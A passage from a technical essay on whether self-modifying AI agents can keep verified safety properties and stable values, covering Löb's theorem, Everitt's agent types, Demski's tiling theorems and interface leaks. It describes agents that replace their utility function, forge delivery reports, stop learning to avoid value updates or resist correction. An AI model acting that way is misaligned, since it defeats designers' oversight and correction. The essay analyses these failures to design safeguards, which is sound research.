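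Letting the second agent act on its own is harder. Weaver introduces numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, where each is one more than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that the action makes its goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning "it is assertible that it is assertible that …" with κ₁ repetitions. The first agent knows that the second will act only if it can prove the same with κ₂ repetitions. Everything provable is assertible, which adds one repetition and gives κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. The first agent may therefore activate the second, which may activate a third.

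Ordinary whole numbers cannot count down forever like this. The axioms are still consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those. Weaver admits that the approach is nonstandard and suspects that any solution would have to be, unless someone changes the problem. Weaver also assumes without proof that the earlier theorems still hold once these numbers are in the system.

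### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implement a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They define a copy of the logic (inner HOL) inside the ordinary one (outer HOL). Outer HOL proves that every theorem of inner HOL is true in any model of its axioms. The software then builds a model in which each statement means the same as it does in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore true in outer HOL.

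Because of Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption to do this, namely that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountably infinite size that one can't reach by taking the set of all subsets of a smaller set, or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Inner HOL doesn't have this assumption, so it can't use the same principle to trust a third copy. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 such cardinals, it can trust proofs that assume n of them. Like the sequence from T₇ down to T₀, this on its own allows only a fixed number of modifications.

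To remove the limit, Fallenstein and Kumar use a version of the κ method called model polymorphism. Consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any versions it permits are safe for t updates, and let C(t) mean that there are t nested cardinals. For every version v, HOL4 proves:

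If inner HOL proves "for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for every t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Suppose the current system v₀ is safe until its first update and installs v only if it has the proof described in this rule. With t + 1 cardinals, every version that v₀ installs is safe for t updates, so v₀ is safe for t + 1. The argument needs one more cardinal but also covers one more update, so its conclusion about v₀ has the same form as the statement that v₀ requires to be proved about its successors. Those successors can therefore use the same argument.

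The designers still have to assume C(t) for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinity, would be more than enough. Set theorists often study this assumption, but standard set theory can't prove it if consistent. The file's safety depends on such assumptions, but a fault in the processor is probably a greater risk. The implementation has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof. Fallenstein and Kumar leave its use in an actual self-modifying system to future work.

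### Logics that block the theorem

Löb's proof works for belief and knowledge as well as provability if the reasoner can form sentences about its own beliefs and meets three conditions:

- It believes the consequences of its beliefs.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.
- When it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that S5, the most common logic of knowledge, satisfies all three and also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If S5 allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, becomes inconsistent for a similar reason.

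Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop the third condition, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. In one, an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement, and in the other, only if it has some evidence, possibly inconclusive, that it knows the statement. Both logics block the derivation of Löb's theorem while keeping the principle that whatever an agent knows is true.

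This plausibly describes people, who are often unsure what they know, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on formal proofs. The third condition holds for provability in any theory T as strong as PA, because if T proves φ, a finite calculation can check the proof, and T can reproduce that calculation. A gate based on one of Ahrenbach's logics would therefore have to accept some evidence other than proof in such a theory.

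### Keeping the checker fixed

The designers can avoid most of this by never letting the checker change. In the simple scheme Fallenstein and Kumar describe for their operating system, a new version needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. It must also pass a textual check that its replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either unchanged or absent. The designers then have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. They do this from outside, like the people who set up Amin's tower, so the agent never has to prove its own theory sound. Weaver similarly suggests that the second agent could be allowed to prove theorems but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

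Many modifications don't raise the problem. A proof that a new payment routine respects the cap deals with the routine's test and arithmetic. It makes no claim about what the routine will prove, because the routine doesn't prove anything. A proposer can also choose routines that are easy to verify.

A defender of the research on Löb's theorem could reply that the first agent can't examine the millionth version in this way, so it has to argue that the millionth version is safe because every earlier version approved only safe successors. This reply is convincing only if the gate itself changes, because with a fixed gate the designers have already made that argument for all versions by induction.

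A system free to improve itself would have reasons to change its gate. For example, a faster checker would let it consider more modifications. Fallenstein and Kumar mention the proof checker Milawa, which allows this without a solution to the Löbian obstacle. Milawa accepts a new checker if there is a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This proof doesn't need to show that either checker is right. If the original checker's theorems are true, so are the theorems of every later checker.

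The agent can't use Milawa's rule to adopt axioms that prove new theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would again require a reflection principle. For a spending cap, the agent loses very little by giving up new axioms, since proofs about ordinary software rarely need anything beyond standard mathematics.

It may be harder to define what has to stay fixed. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system might eventually spread over many computers, with no single program serving as the agent. Even the purchasing agent could leave its own gate unchanged, write a second agent and run it on a rented server. To approve this as an ordinary action, the gate would have to predict what the second agent will do, and if that agent acts on its own proofs, the Löbian obstacle returns. The designers can require every agent the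 system creates to include an exact copy of the gate, but then the interface has to treat launching a program anywhere as a modification step.

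## Whether an agent would choose to keep its values

A gate limits the modifications an agent can make, but the agent may still want to make ones the gate forbids. If it does, the designers have to close every other route to its code, including routes they haven't thought of. Abram Demski, who studies how agents could trust their successors, describes this in *Seeking Collaborators* as being in a fight with the system. Even with a gate in place, an agent would be safer if it had no wish to change its values.

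Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

### Three ways to evaluate a modification

Their models let the agent choose a new policy or utility function at every step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a modification, because a learning agent follows one fixed rule for turning its experience into actions. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor γ the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ).

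Suppose the purchasing agent's utility function u₁ rewards useful supplies. Its purchases earn 0.6 per round and γ is 0.9, so it expects a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It could instead install a utility function that always equals 1. The successor would then have no reason to buy anything useful, so assume it stops buying. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value this change differently:

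| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of the change | Value of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Its current one | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The successor's | 0.6 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, because 10 is the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for such an agent. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its constant utility, and could be hard to stop.

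The ignorant agent doesn't realise that modifying itself will affect what it does later. It is therefore indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world typically build agents of this kind.

The realistic agent rejects the change because it foresees that its successor will stop buying supplies, and it judges this by u₁. Write Q₁(h, a) for the realistic value, according to u₁, of taking action a after history h. If the agent's first policy π₁ is optimal by this measure, then every later policy πₜ satisfies:

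Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy acts optimally by u₁ and the agent considers a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than π₁. Because the current policy acts optimally, the agent doesn't install it.

The agent may still modify itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that are equally good according to u₁. *Model-based Utility Functions* showed that some optimal policy makes no modifications. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result also holds for ignorant agents, since an indifferent agent can always choose not to modify itself. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

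The theorem applies only to histories that the agent's own choices can produce. If a hardware fault causes an action that the agent would never choose, a successor may behave badly afterward. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering by the agent with the information that u₁ uses. If u₁ counts delivery reports, the agent could keep u₁ and forge the reports.

### Small errors in choosing

Real agents don't always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore study agents that come within ε of the best possible total. They prove that the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with going back to the first policy, can grow to as much as:

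min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

At step 1, the agent discounts a loss of δ at step t to γᵗ⁻¹δ. It stays within its error limit ε if this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned. Making ε ten times smaller delays this by only 22 steps.

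Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes close to this limit. For the purchasing agent, it would be a sequence of policies that each install the next one, where the first 66 buy useful supplies and the rest buy nothing. Whatever situation the first policy starts in, 65 more good ones follow it, so its total is always within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent with that accuracy that never changed its program would be just as accurate at step 67, but by then this agent is no longer running the first policy and buys nothing.

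The formula also averages over possible observations. With the same numbers, the agent could install a successor that does nothing useful after an observation that has probability 0.001. This would lower expected utility by at most 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is within the limit.

Mistaken knowledge doesn't compound in this way, as long as the agent optimises perfectly. Suppose its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. Its total is then at most 2ε/(1− γ) below the best possible, or 0.2 with these numbers. Every successor has to be optimal by the same slightly wrong utility function, so the limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. If the agent's beliefs about what it will observe are wrong by up to ε, the corresponding limit is:

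2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This loss is about 1.65 out of 10, much larger than 0.2, but it still doesn't grow. The loss from using the wrong discount factor doesn't grow either.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. If people cared about the future as little as the agent does, the loss would never be worth more than ε to them. The danger arises when designers add discounting to make planning easier but still care about the distant future. A gate that enforces an invariant doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same test at every step.

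Agents may also choose modifications on too little evidence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines systems that change how they learn. Learning theory can guarantee that a system with enough training examples will do well on new ones, but only if there is a limit on the range of patterns the system can fit. The paper proves that such guarantees still hold after self-modification if and only if a single limit, rather than a separate one for each version, covers everything the system could learn after any reachable series of changes.

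### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Even a perfect optimiser may want to modify itself if its method of making decisions is inconsistent over time. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

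An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, and under the most popular decision theories it should refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason to self-modify. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing any evidence, so it pays without modifying itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when such an agent would choose not to interfere with its later decisions. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this choice, because the agent compares expected utilities instead of looking for proofs.

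In the paper's terms, an agent trusts a later decision if it wouldn't prefer to modify that decision, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Whether an agent would choose to keep its values always depends on which modifications are available, so the paper needs an interface.

### Policy-points and effective policies

A policy assigns an action to each observation, and an observation includes everything the agent remembers. A policy-point is one entry in the policy, a pair (o, a) that means "when you observe o, do a".

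For a self-modifying action a, mod(a) is the set of policy-points that a forces into the policy. The imitation of a, written â, looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, if a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, â would be pretending to use the iron.

Suppose the purchasing agent can edit a settings file on Monday so that it refuses an offer of toner on Tuesday. Then mod(edit) contains one policy-point, (toner offer, refuse). The operation elim(π, o, a) removes a modification a that policy π makes at observation o:

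- At o, the new policy performs â.
- At any observation listed in mod(a), it takes the action that a would have forced.
- Everywhere else, it does the same as π.

The effective policy eff(π) is the result of repeating this until no modifications remain. Here one repetition is enough:

| Observation | π | eff(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the settings file is open | Edit the file | Pretend to edit the file |
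| Tuesday: a seller offers toner | Accept | Refuse |
| Wednesday: a seller offers paper | Accept | Accept |

An agent that follows π will refuse the toner because it will have edited the file by then. An agent that follows eff(π) behaves the same way without editing the file.

Demski and colleagues have to assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy. This rules out two edits that force different answers to the same offer, if the result depends on which edit elim handles first. It also rules out both endless loops of modifications and edits that change an action the agent has already taken.

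### Policy Fairness

The main assumption about the environment is Policy Fairness. Write E(u | π) for the utility that the agent expects if its policy is π. Then:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂).

This means that the purchasing agent's reason for refusing the toner makes no difference. A seller can't give a discount to agents that have edited their settings, and the edit can't use up computing time that the agent needs for something else. In effect, Policy Fairness assumes that nothing below the interface affects the world except through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption, that neither the agent's utility nor the observations it expects depend on its modifications.

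Demski and colleagues say some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same. They consider it fair to penalise an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but unfair to penalise it for being written in C++. Real environments can be unfair in this sense, as the next section describes.

The expectation in the formula is the agent's own, so Policy Fairness depends only on what the agent believes. If the agent wrongly believes that sellers reward edited settings, it may want to edit them. If sellers do reward edits but the agent doesn't know it, the theorem still holds, although the agent loses money.

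The paper's first theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once by maximising E(u | π). Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself:

1. Let π be any policy that includes a self-modification.
2. eff(π) contains no self-modifications, so there is nothing left to remove and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π)).
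4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy that doesn't modify itself.

The theorem allows ties, so if u gives no weight to the spending cap, the agent may be indifferent between keeping the payment routine and replacing it with one that ignores the cap. Designers who want the cap to remain would still need a gate, or a utility function that penalizes breaking the cap.

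Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every decision in advance, so the agent never has to trust one decision when making another. The result therefore doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

### Trusting a decision not yet made

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses one action at a time. At each observation o, it takes the action a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a), while remaining uncertain about its other choices. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself.

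Suppose an agent must press either a red or a green button on each of two attempts. An experimenter erases its memory of the first press but tells it which attempt it is on. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press green on the other attempt with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q for pressing green and 5(1 − q) for pressing red. It therefore presses red whenever q is below ⅓, even though pressing green twice is the best policy. Such an agent has a reason to modify itself so that it chooses whole policies.

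The second theorem excludes such problems with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own policy π\*, then each of its actions must also look at least as good as the action π\* would take. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. By Policy Fairness, eff(π\*) is as good as π\* overall. By Policy Coordination, the action eff(π\*) takes at that observation must then look at least as good as the modification. Since that action isn't a modification, this contradicts the strict preference.

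Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". It nearly assumes that the agent trusts itself, which the theorem was supposed to explain.

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will choose. Suppose the purchasing agent has the following expected utilities:

| | Accept toner on Tuesday | Refuse toner on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Buy paper on Monday | 4 | 8 |
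| Pretend to edit the file on Monday | 3 | 7 |

On Monday, the agent can also really edit the file, which forces it to refuse the toner. The theorem first assumes Limited Self-Modification: each modification changes exactly one policy-point, which can't be its own, and can't force the agent to make another modification. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Really editing the file is worth the same as pretending to edit it and refusing the toner anyway, which is 7. This assumption is Fine-Grained Fairness.
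2. The best pair of actions without a modification is worth at least as much. Here it is to buy paper and refuse the toner, which is worth 8.
3. Suppose the agent knows that its action on Tuesday will belong to the best pair, but not which action that is. It must still expect at least 8 from its best choice on Monday. This is Faith in Joint Argmax. (An argmax is the option with the highest value.)
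4. The agent is certain that the action that looks best for Tuesday on its own is also the one in the best pair. This is Action Coordination, and the button problem can violate it.
5. The agent is certain that on Tuesday it will take whichever action looks best by UDT 1.0. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The condition in step 3 therefore adds nothing to what the agent already believes, so it expects at least 8 from buying paper.

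Buying paper is worth at least 8 and editing the file is worth 7, so the agent leaves its settings alone. It trusts its Tuesday decision because of how it will make that decision, without working out what the decision will be.

This result requires Faith in Joint Argmax. Without it, the agent might know that it will choose well on Tuesday but not have worked out which answer it will choose, and so give each a probability of ½. Buying paper would then seem worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. Editing the file would still be worth 7, so the agent would modify itself to force a choice that it was going to make anyway.

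Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they think it almost violates the Vingean principle.

### What the third theorem leaves out

The third theorem applies only to modifications that change one policy-point. This excludes the purchasing agent's most ordinary modification, a new planner, which changes what the agent does in a huge number of situations. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this limit considerably but not remove it, especially for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

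All three theorems assume that a modification forces the same policy-points whatever the current policy is, and that it always succeeds. "Refuse toner on Tuesday" meets the first condition, but "do the opposite of what you would have done" doesn't. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* drops the second assumption. It gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than treating self-modification as a separate kind of action.

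The third theorem also requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues point to a framework by Christiano and others that allows this kind of self-reference without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

UDT raises a further difficulty because it relies on what the agent believed before it saw any evidence. An agent with limited computing power may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics and its own programs, since it hasn't had time to think. Following those beliefs forever would be unwise. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had learned from its later thinking whenever that helps, but they don't yet know how to define one.

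Demski's more recent plans, described on MATS's *Abram Demski* page, are to study agents that do update on evidence. The plans use logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve its beliefs over time. Demski would model human scientific and philosophical progress as one such reasoner and AI progress as another, and study when one should trust the other.

### Letting the agent learn how good its choices are

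A 2026 paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption that the agent knows the value of its future choices. It first supposes that the agent underestimates that value by at most ε. No later step in the proof enlarges this error, so the agent prefers a modification by at most ε. In the toner example, an agent that expected 7.5 instead of 8 from buying paper would still leave its settings alone.

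The agent then faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns what each pair of actions is worth. If εₜ is its error in round t, the paper proves that under certain conditions:

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows

The agent's average preference for modifying itself therefore approaches zero too. Assuming that the average error approaches zero is more believable than assuming exact knowledge from the start, but it is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. Suppose the agent strongly wants to modify itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with an error of 1 in each of those rounds and no error in the others. After 1,000 rounds, its average error is only 0.004, but there will always be another round in which it wants to modify itself. One bad modification could cause serious harm, so designers would still need a gate for those rounds.

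The paper offers three sets of conditions for its result:

- One set makes the agent's choice in one situation independent of its choice in the other, and also requires one action to be best whatever the agent does elsewhere.
- Another drops the independence condition. It requires only that the action the agent actually takes is best whatever it does in the other situation. The agent may then settle for a policy that isn't the best overall.
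- The last requires the agent to keep trying every pair of ordinary actions, but less and less often. It can then find the best pair without either of the conditions above.

The proof assumes that each pair of actions keeps the same average reward, so it doesn't cover exploration that does permanent damage. The agent can learn the value of editing the file without making any real modification, by pretending to edit it and separately refusing the toner. But Everitt and colleagues warn that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. The commitment to explore would then need protection too.

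The new theorems keep the limit of one policy-point per modification. They also assume that the successor continues with the same learning process and estimates. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor learns separately, which is likely if the agent builds a new system instead of editing itself.

### Stable values can be bad values

None of these proofs depends on what the utility function rewards. If a purchasing agent that values useful supplies and another that values emptying the bank account both use UDT 1.1 and satisfy Policy Fairness, neither strictly prefers to modify itself. An agent's not wanting to change is therefore no evidence that it has good values. Everitt and colleagues leave open how designers could specify good values.

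Stability can also prevent improvement. Designers might intend an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent judges those changes by its current utility function, so it may modify itself to stop learning.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this problem by constructing goals that lead an agent to accept updates to them. It calls a goal recursively corrigible if the goal is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. A goal fails this test if it leads an agent to accept correction but build a successor that resists correction.

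The paper also defines the opposite problem, goal tampering, in which an agent has an incentive to get its goal changed. The test caps the value the agent expects after a change of goal at the value it would expect if the goal stayed the same. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent stood to gain from a change of goal. The hedonistic agent fails this test because it expects a value of 10 from a constant utility of 1 and only 6 from its current goal.

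Demski and colleagues frame corrigibility as an AI system trusting people, meaning that it does not want to interfere with their decisions. They think the reverse case, where people must decide whether to trust an AI system, is perhaps more important than an agent's trust in its successors. A theorem for that case would need people to compare the agent with the alternatives using their own beliefs and values, whereas in the three theorems here the agent makes that comparison using its own.

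## What the interface leaves out

The theorems about UDT assume Policy Fairness, which means that nothing beneath the interface affects the world except through the agent's actions. Every guarantee over an interface needs some assumption like this, because a proof can't use facts that the interface omits. If the truth of V depends on one of those facts, the guarantee can fail.

### A limit on every proof from a description

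Write D(M) for the abstract description of an implementation M. The following lemma applies to every proof method covered so far:

If D(M₁) = D(M₂) and M₂ violates V, then no sound proof from D(M₁) alone can establish that M₁ satisfies V.

To see why, suppose there were such a proof. It would use nothing about M₁ except D(M₁), which is also the description of M₂. The same proof would therefore show that M₂ satisfies V, which is false. A sound proof can't have a false conclusion, so there is no such proof.

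For example, suppose two purchasing agents run the same payment routine, which sets t = s + c, where s is the amount already spent and c is the cost of the proposed purchase, and pays if t ≤ 100. The description contains only the routine's text. One agent's machine can store whole numbers of any size. The other stores each number in 8 bits, which hold values from −128 to 127, and larger values wrap around to the bottom of that range. If the second agent has spent 70 and considers a purchase of 60, its machine stores the sum, 130, as −126. The agent therefore pays, and its total spending reaches 130. The first agent would refuse the purchase, but no proof from the routine's text alone can show that it stays within the cap, because the same proof would apply to the second agent.

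A more powerful theorem prover wouldn't help, because the missing fact isn't in the description. The designers have to add it, and the guarantee then covers only the implementations where that fact is true. Most hidden facts, such as the colour of the machine's case, don't need adding because they make no difference to the cap. The refinement paradox is a less obvious case, in which two successors refine the same specification but only one keeps a customer's secret.

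### Programs that can read each other's code

An interface usually treats two programs as interchangeable if they behave the same way. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the result of any program that contains either. For example, the function (λx.x) returns its input, so a programmer would normally expect to be able to replace (λx.x) 0 with 0.

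This stops working if programs can read each other's text. In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998), Mitchell Wand studied a very small language with this ability. According to the abstract, two pieces of code in this language are contextually equivalent, meaning interchangeable in any program, only if they are identical apart from the names of their internal variables. For example, (λx.x) 0 is no longer equivalent to 0.

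The blog post *Explicit evaluation* (2013) reduces the reason to a short argument:

1. Suppose the language has a context Q that turns any piece of code into data recording its text.
2. If S₁ and S₂ have different texts, then Q[S₁] and Q[S₂] are different results.
3. A larger program can therefore tell S₁ and S₂ apart, so they are not contextually equivalent.

The auditing program that blocks purchases when the payment routine's text changes is a context of this kind. It threatens guarantees that rely on replacing a component with an equivalent one, but not the spending cap, whose proof already covers planners that have read the routine. Parametricity can also fail, because a planner that can read the machine's memory may work out how to forge payment tokens.

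Language designers can avoid the collapse by changing how programs get access to code. Wand's language runs code by default and has special contexts that treat it as data. *Explicit evaluation* describes a language that does the opposite, in which code is inert data until an instruction called eval runs it in some environment e. Programs can still tell different texts apart, but there is now a more useful kind of equivalence:

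For every environment e, [eval T₁ e] ≅ [eval T₂ e].

Here ≅ means contextual equivalence, so T₁ and T₂ are interchangeable once something has scheduled them to run. No surrounding program can intercept them at that point and read their text instead. This doesn't contradict Wand's theorem, which is about the texts themselves. For the purchasing agent, the formula suggests letting components call the payment routine without letting them read its text.

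The post also credits Albert Meyer with noticing that quoting code is harmless if the language requires the quoted code to be fixed before the program starts. A preprocessor can then replace each quotation with instructions for building the same list from single symbols. An agent could use this to carry a copy of its original source code without being able to read the components it installs later.

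Amin asks which equivalences survive when a gate controls changes to a language's meaning. namin's *lean-emerald*, a shorter rebuild of one of Amin's proofs about reflective towers, recovers some for pure expressions, which don't try to change the tower:

- (λx.x) 0 and 0 give the same value under any gate.
- Every pure expression gives the same value whichever gate is in place.
- If two pure expressions agree under one gate, they agree under every gate.

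These results recover only part of what Wand's theorem rules out, because they vary the gate, whereas Wand's definition varies the whole surrounding program. Another of the project's theorems is closer to what a user would want. A pure program that gives a value on the original tower gives the same value on a tower whose changes were all proved to be conservative extensions. The rebuild has about 3,600 lines of code instead of 19,000, partly because it drops shared memory. Each level of the tower stores only its rule for applying functions and its policy, so the shorter proof covers a simpler kind of system. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't be made to work.

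If the interface accounts for inspection by including the full text of every component, the guarantee covers only one version of the agent. If it forbids all reading of code, the agent can't study its own program to improve it. A reasonable compromise is to let the proposer read everything but keep components from reading each other while they run. What the proposer reads can affect only its proposals, which the gate checks anyway. The designers have less control over outsiders. A seller might give discounts only to agents whose published code contains a certain module, and an agent that knew this would have a reason, excluded by Policy Fairness, to modify itself.

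### Time, memory and hardware

Interfaces also tend to omit a program's running time and hardware. Sometimes the designers can add these facts without losing much generality. Suppose V requires the payment routine to answer within a second. A proof that the routine finishes within 10,000 instructions covers every processor that runs at least 10,000 instructions per second.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves that moving a learning system between computers of equivalent power changes the number of training examples it needs by at most a constant factor. It also shows that a system can lose the ability to learn some task if it moves to a machine with fixed, finite memory, even when the set of rules it is choosing from stays the same. A guarantee about learning must therefore include a condition on memory. Since every real computer has finite memory, in practice the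 condition would have to be that the memory is large enough for the task.

A successor can also come to depend on physical effects that nobody thought to describe. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's logic cells but had no clock or external components. This was difficult because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

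The algorithm started with 50 random configurations of the cells and tested each one on the real chip. It kept the best configuration unchanged and produced 49 others by recombining and mutating good ones, then repeated the process. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task without any visible errors.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggests that these cells may have influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

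In the wiring diagram, holding an unconnected cell at a constant value can't affect the output. By the lemma, a proof from the diagram therefore couldn't distinguish the working circuit from a broken one. Such a proof would normally also assume that each cell outputs either 0 or 1, but during evolution the circuits produced intermediate voltages that a digital designer would avoid.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the two waves was no longer steady. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

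Engineers usually prevent such effects by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts interact. These restrictions make the digital description accurate. A genetic algorithm that selects only for measured performance does not enforce them, and neither does a self-improving system that keeps whatever scores best on its own hardware.

Designers could require every successor to follow the usual engineering rules, but they might lose efficient designs like Thompson's. If they instead described the physics of one chip in detail, the guarantee would cover only that chip. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages. This would favour circuits that don't depend on any one chip, but Thompson acknowledged that it might not work, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

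### A planner that signs leases

Thompson's unconnected cells affected the output in a way their description ruled out. A leak can also appear when every component does what it should. Suppose the purchasing agent installs a planner that is much better at finding good deals. A supplier offers a printer lease at 20 a month for three years, with nothing to pay on signing. The planner accepts by email. The payment routine has paid nothing, so s stays the same and s ≤ 100 is still true, but the company now owes 36 × 20 = 720.

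The old planner had the same email account but never worked out how to borrow with it. Replacing the planner was a permitted modification, and both agents have the same description. By the lemma, no proof from that description can show that the company's debts stay below 100. The spending cap worked as a limit on debt only because the old planner wasn't very capable.

The designers could add a variable d for future payments the agent has already promised. The payment routine would then have to approve every contract and check that s + d + c ≤ 100. A still better planner might find commitments that d doesn't count, such as cancellation fees or a guarantee of another company's debts. The designers could instead take away the email account and let the planner send only an item number and a price. This would work for planners of any ability, but the agent could no longer negotiate with sellers.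 In general, limiting what a planner can reach is safer than listing everything a clever planner might do, but it makes the agent less useful.

Some guarantees need an explicit measure of capability. Suppose the agent learns from past cases to recognise dishonest sellers. Learning theory can guarantee that with enough examples it will probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever process generates the cases. This guarantee depends on the capacity of the agent's set of rules, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. For example, rules that flag any seller charging more than some threshold price have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or clear any one seller, but given two sellers with different prices, they can't flag the cheaper one and clear the other.

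A self-modifying system can also change its set of rules. Let G contain every rule in every version that the system could reach. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves that the learning guarantee survives exactly when there is a finite number K such that:

VC(G) ≤ K

If there is such a K, standard theory implies that the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to:

(K + log(1/δ))/ε²

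Here ε is the permitted error relative to the best rule, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. If no such K exists, then for any number of examples, the rules in G can sort some larger group of cases in every possible way. The examples the system has seen then place no constraint on the answers to the remaining cases.

Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because choosing between versions is also a form of learning, and those limits don't restrict it. Suppose each version of the agent flags a fixed, finite list of sellers, and every such list has a version. Each version has only one rule, so its VC dimension is 0. But together the versions can divide any finite group of sellers into flagged and unflagged in every possible way, so G has no finite VC dimension. The agent could pick the version that flags exactly the sellers who have cheated before, which would reveal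 nothing about whether the next seller will cheat.

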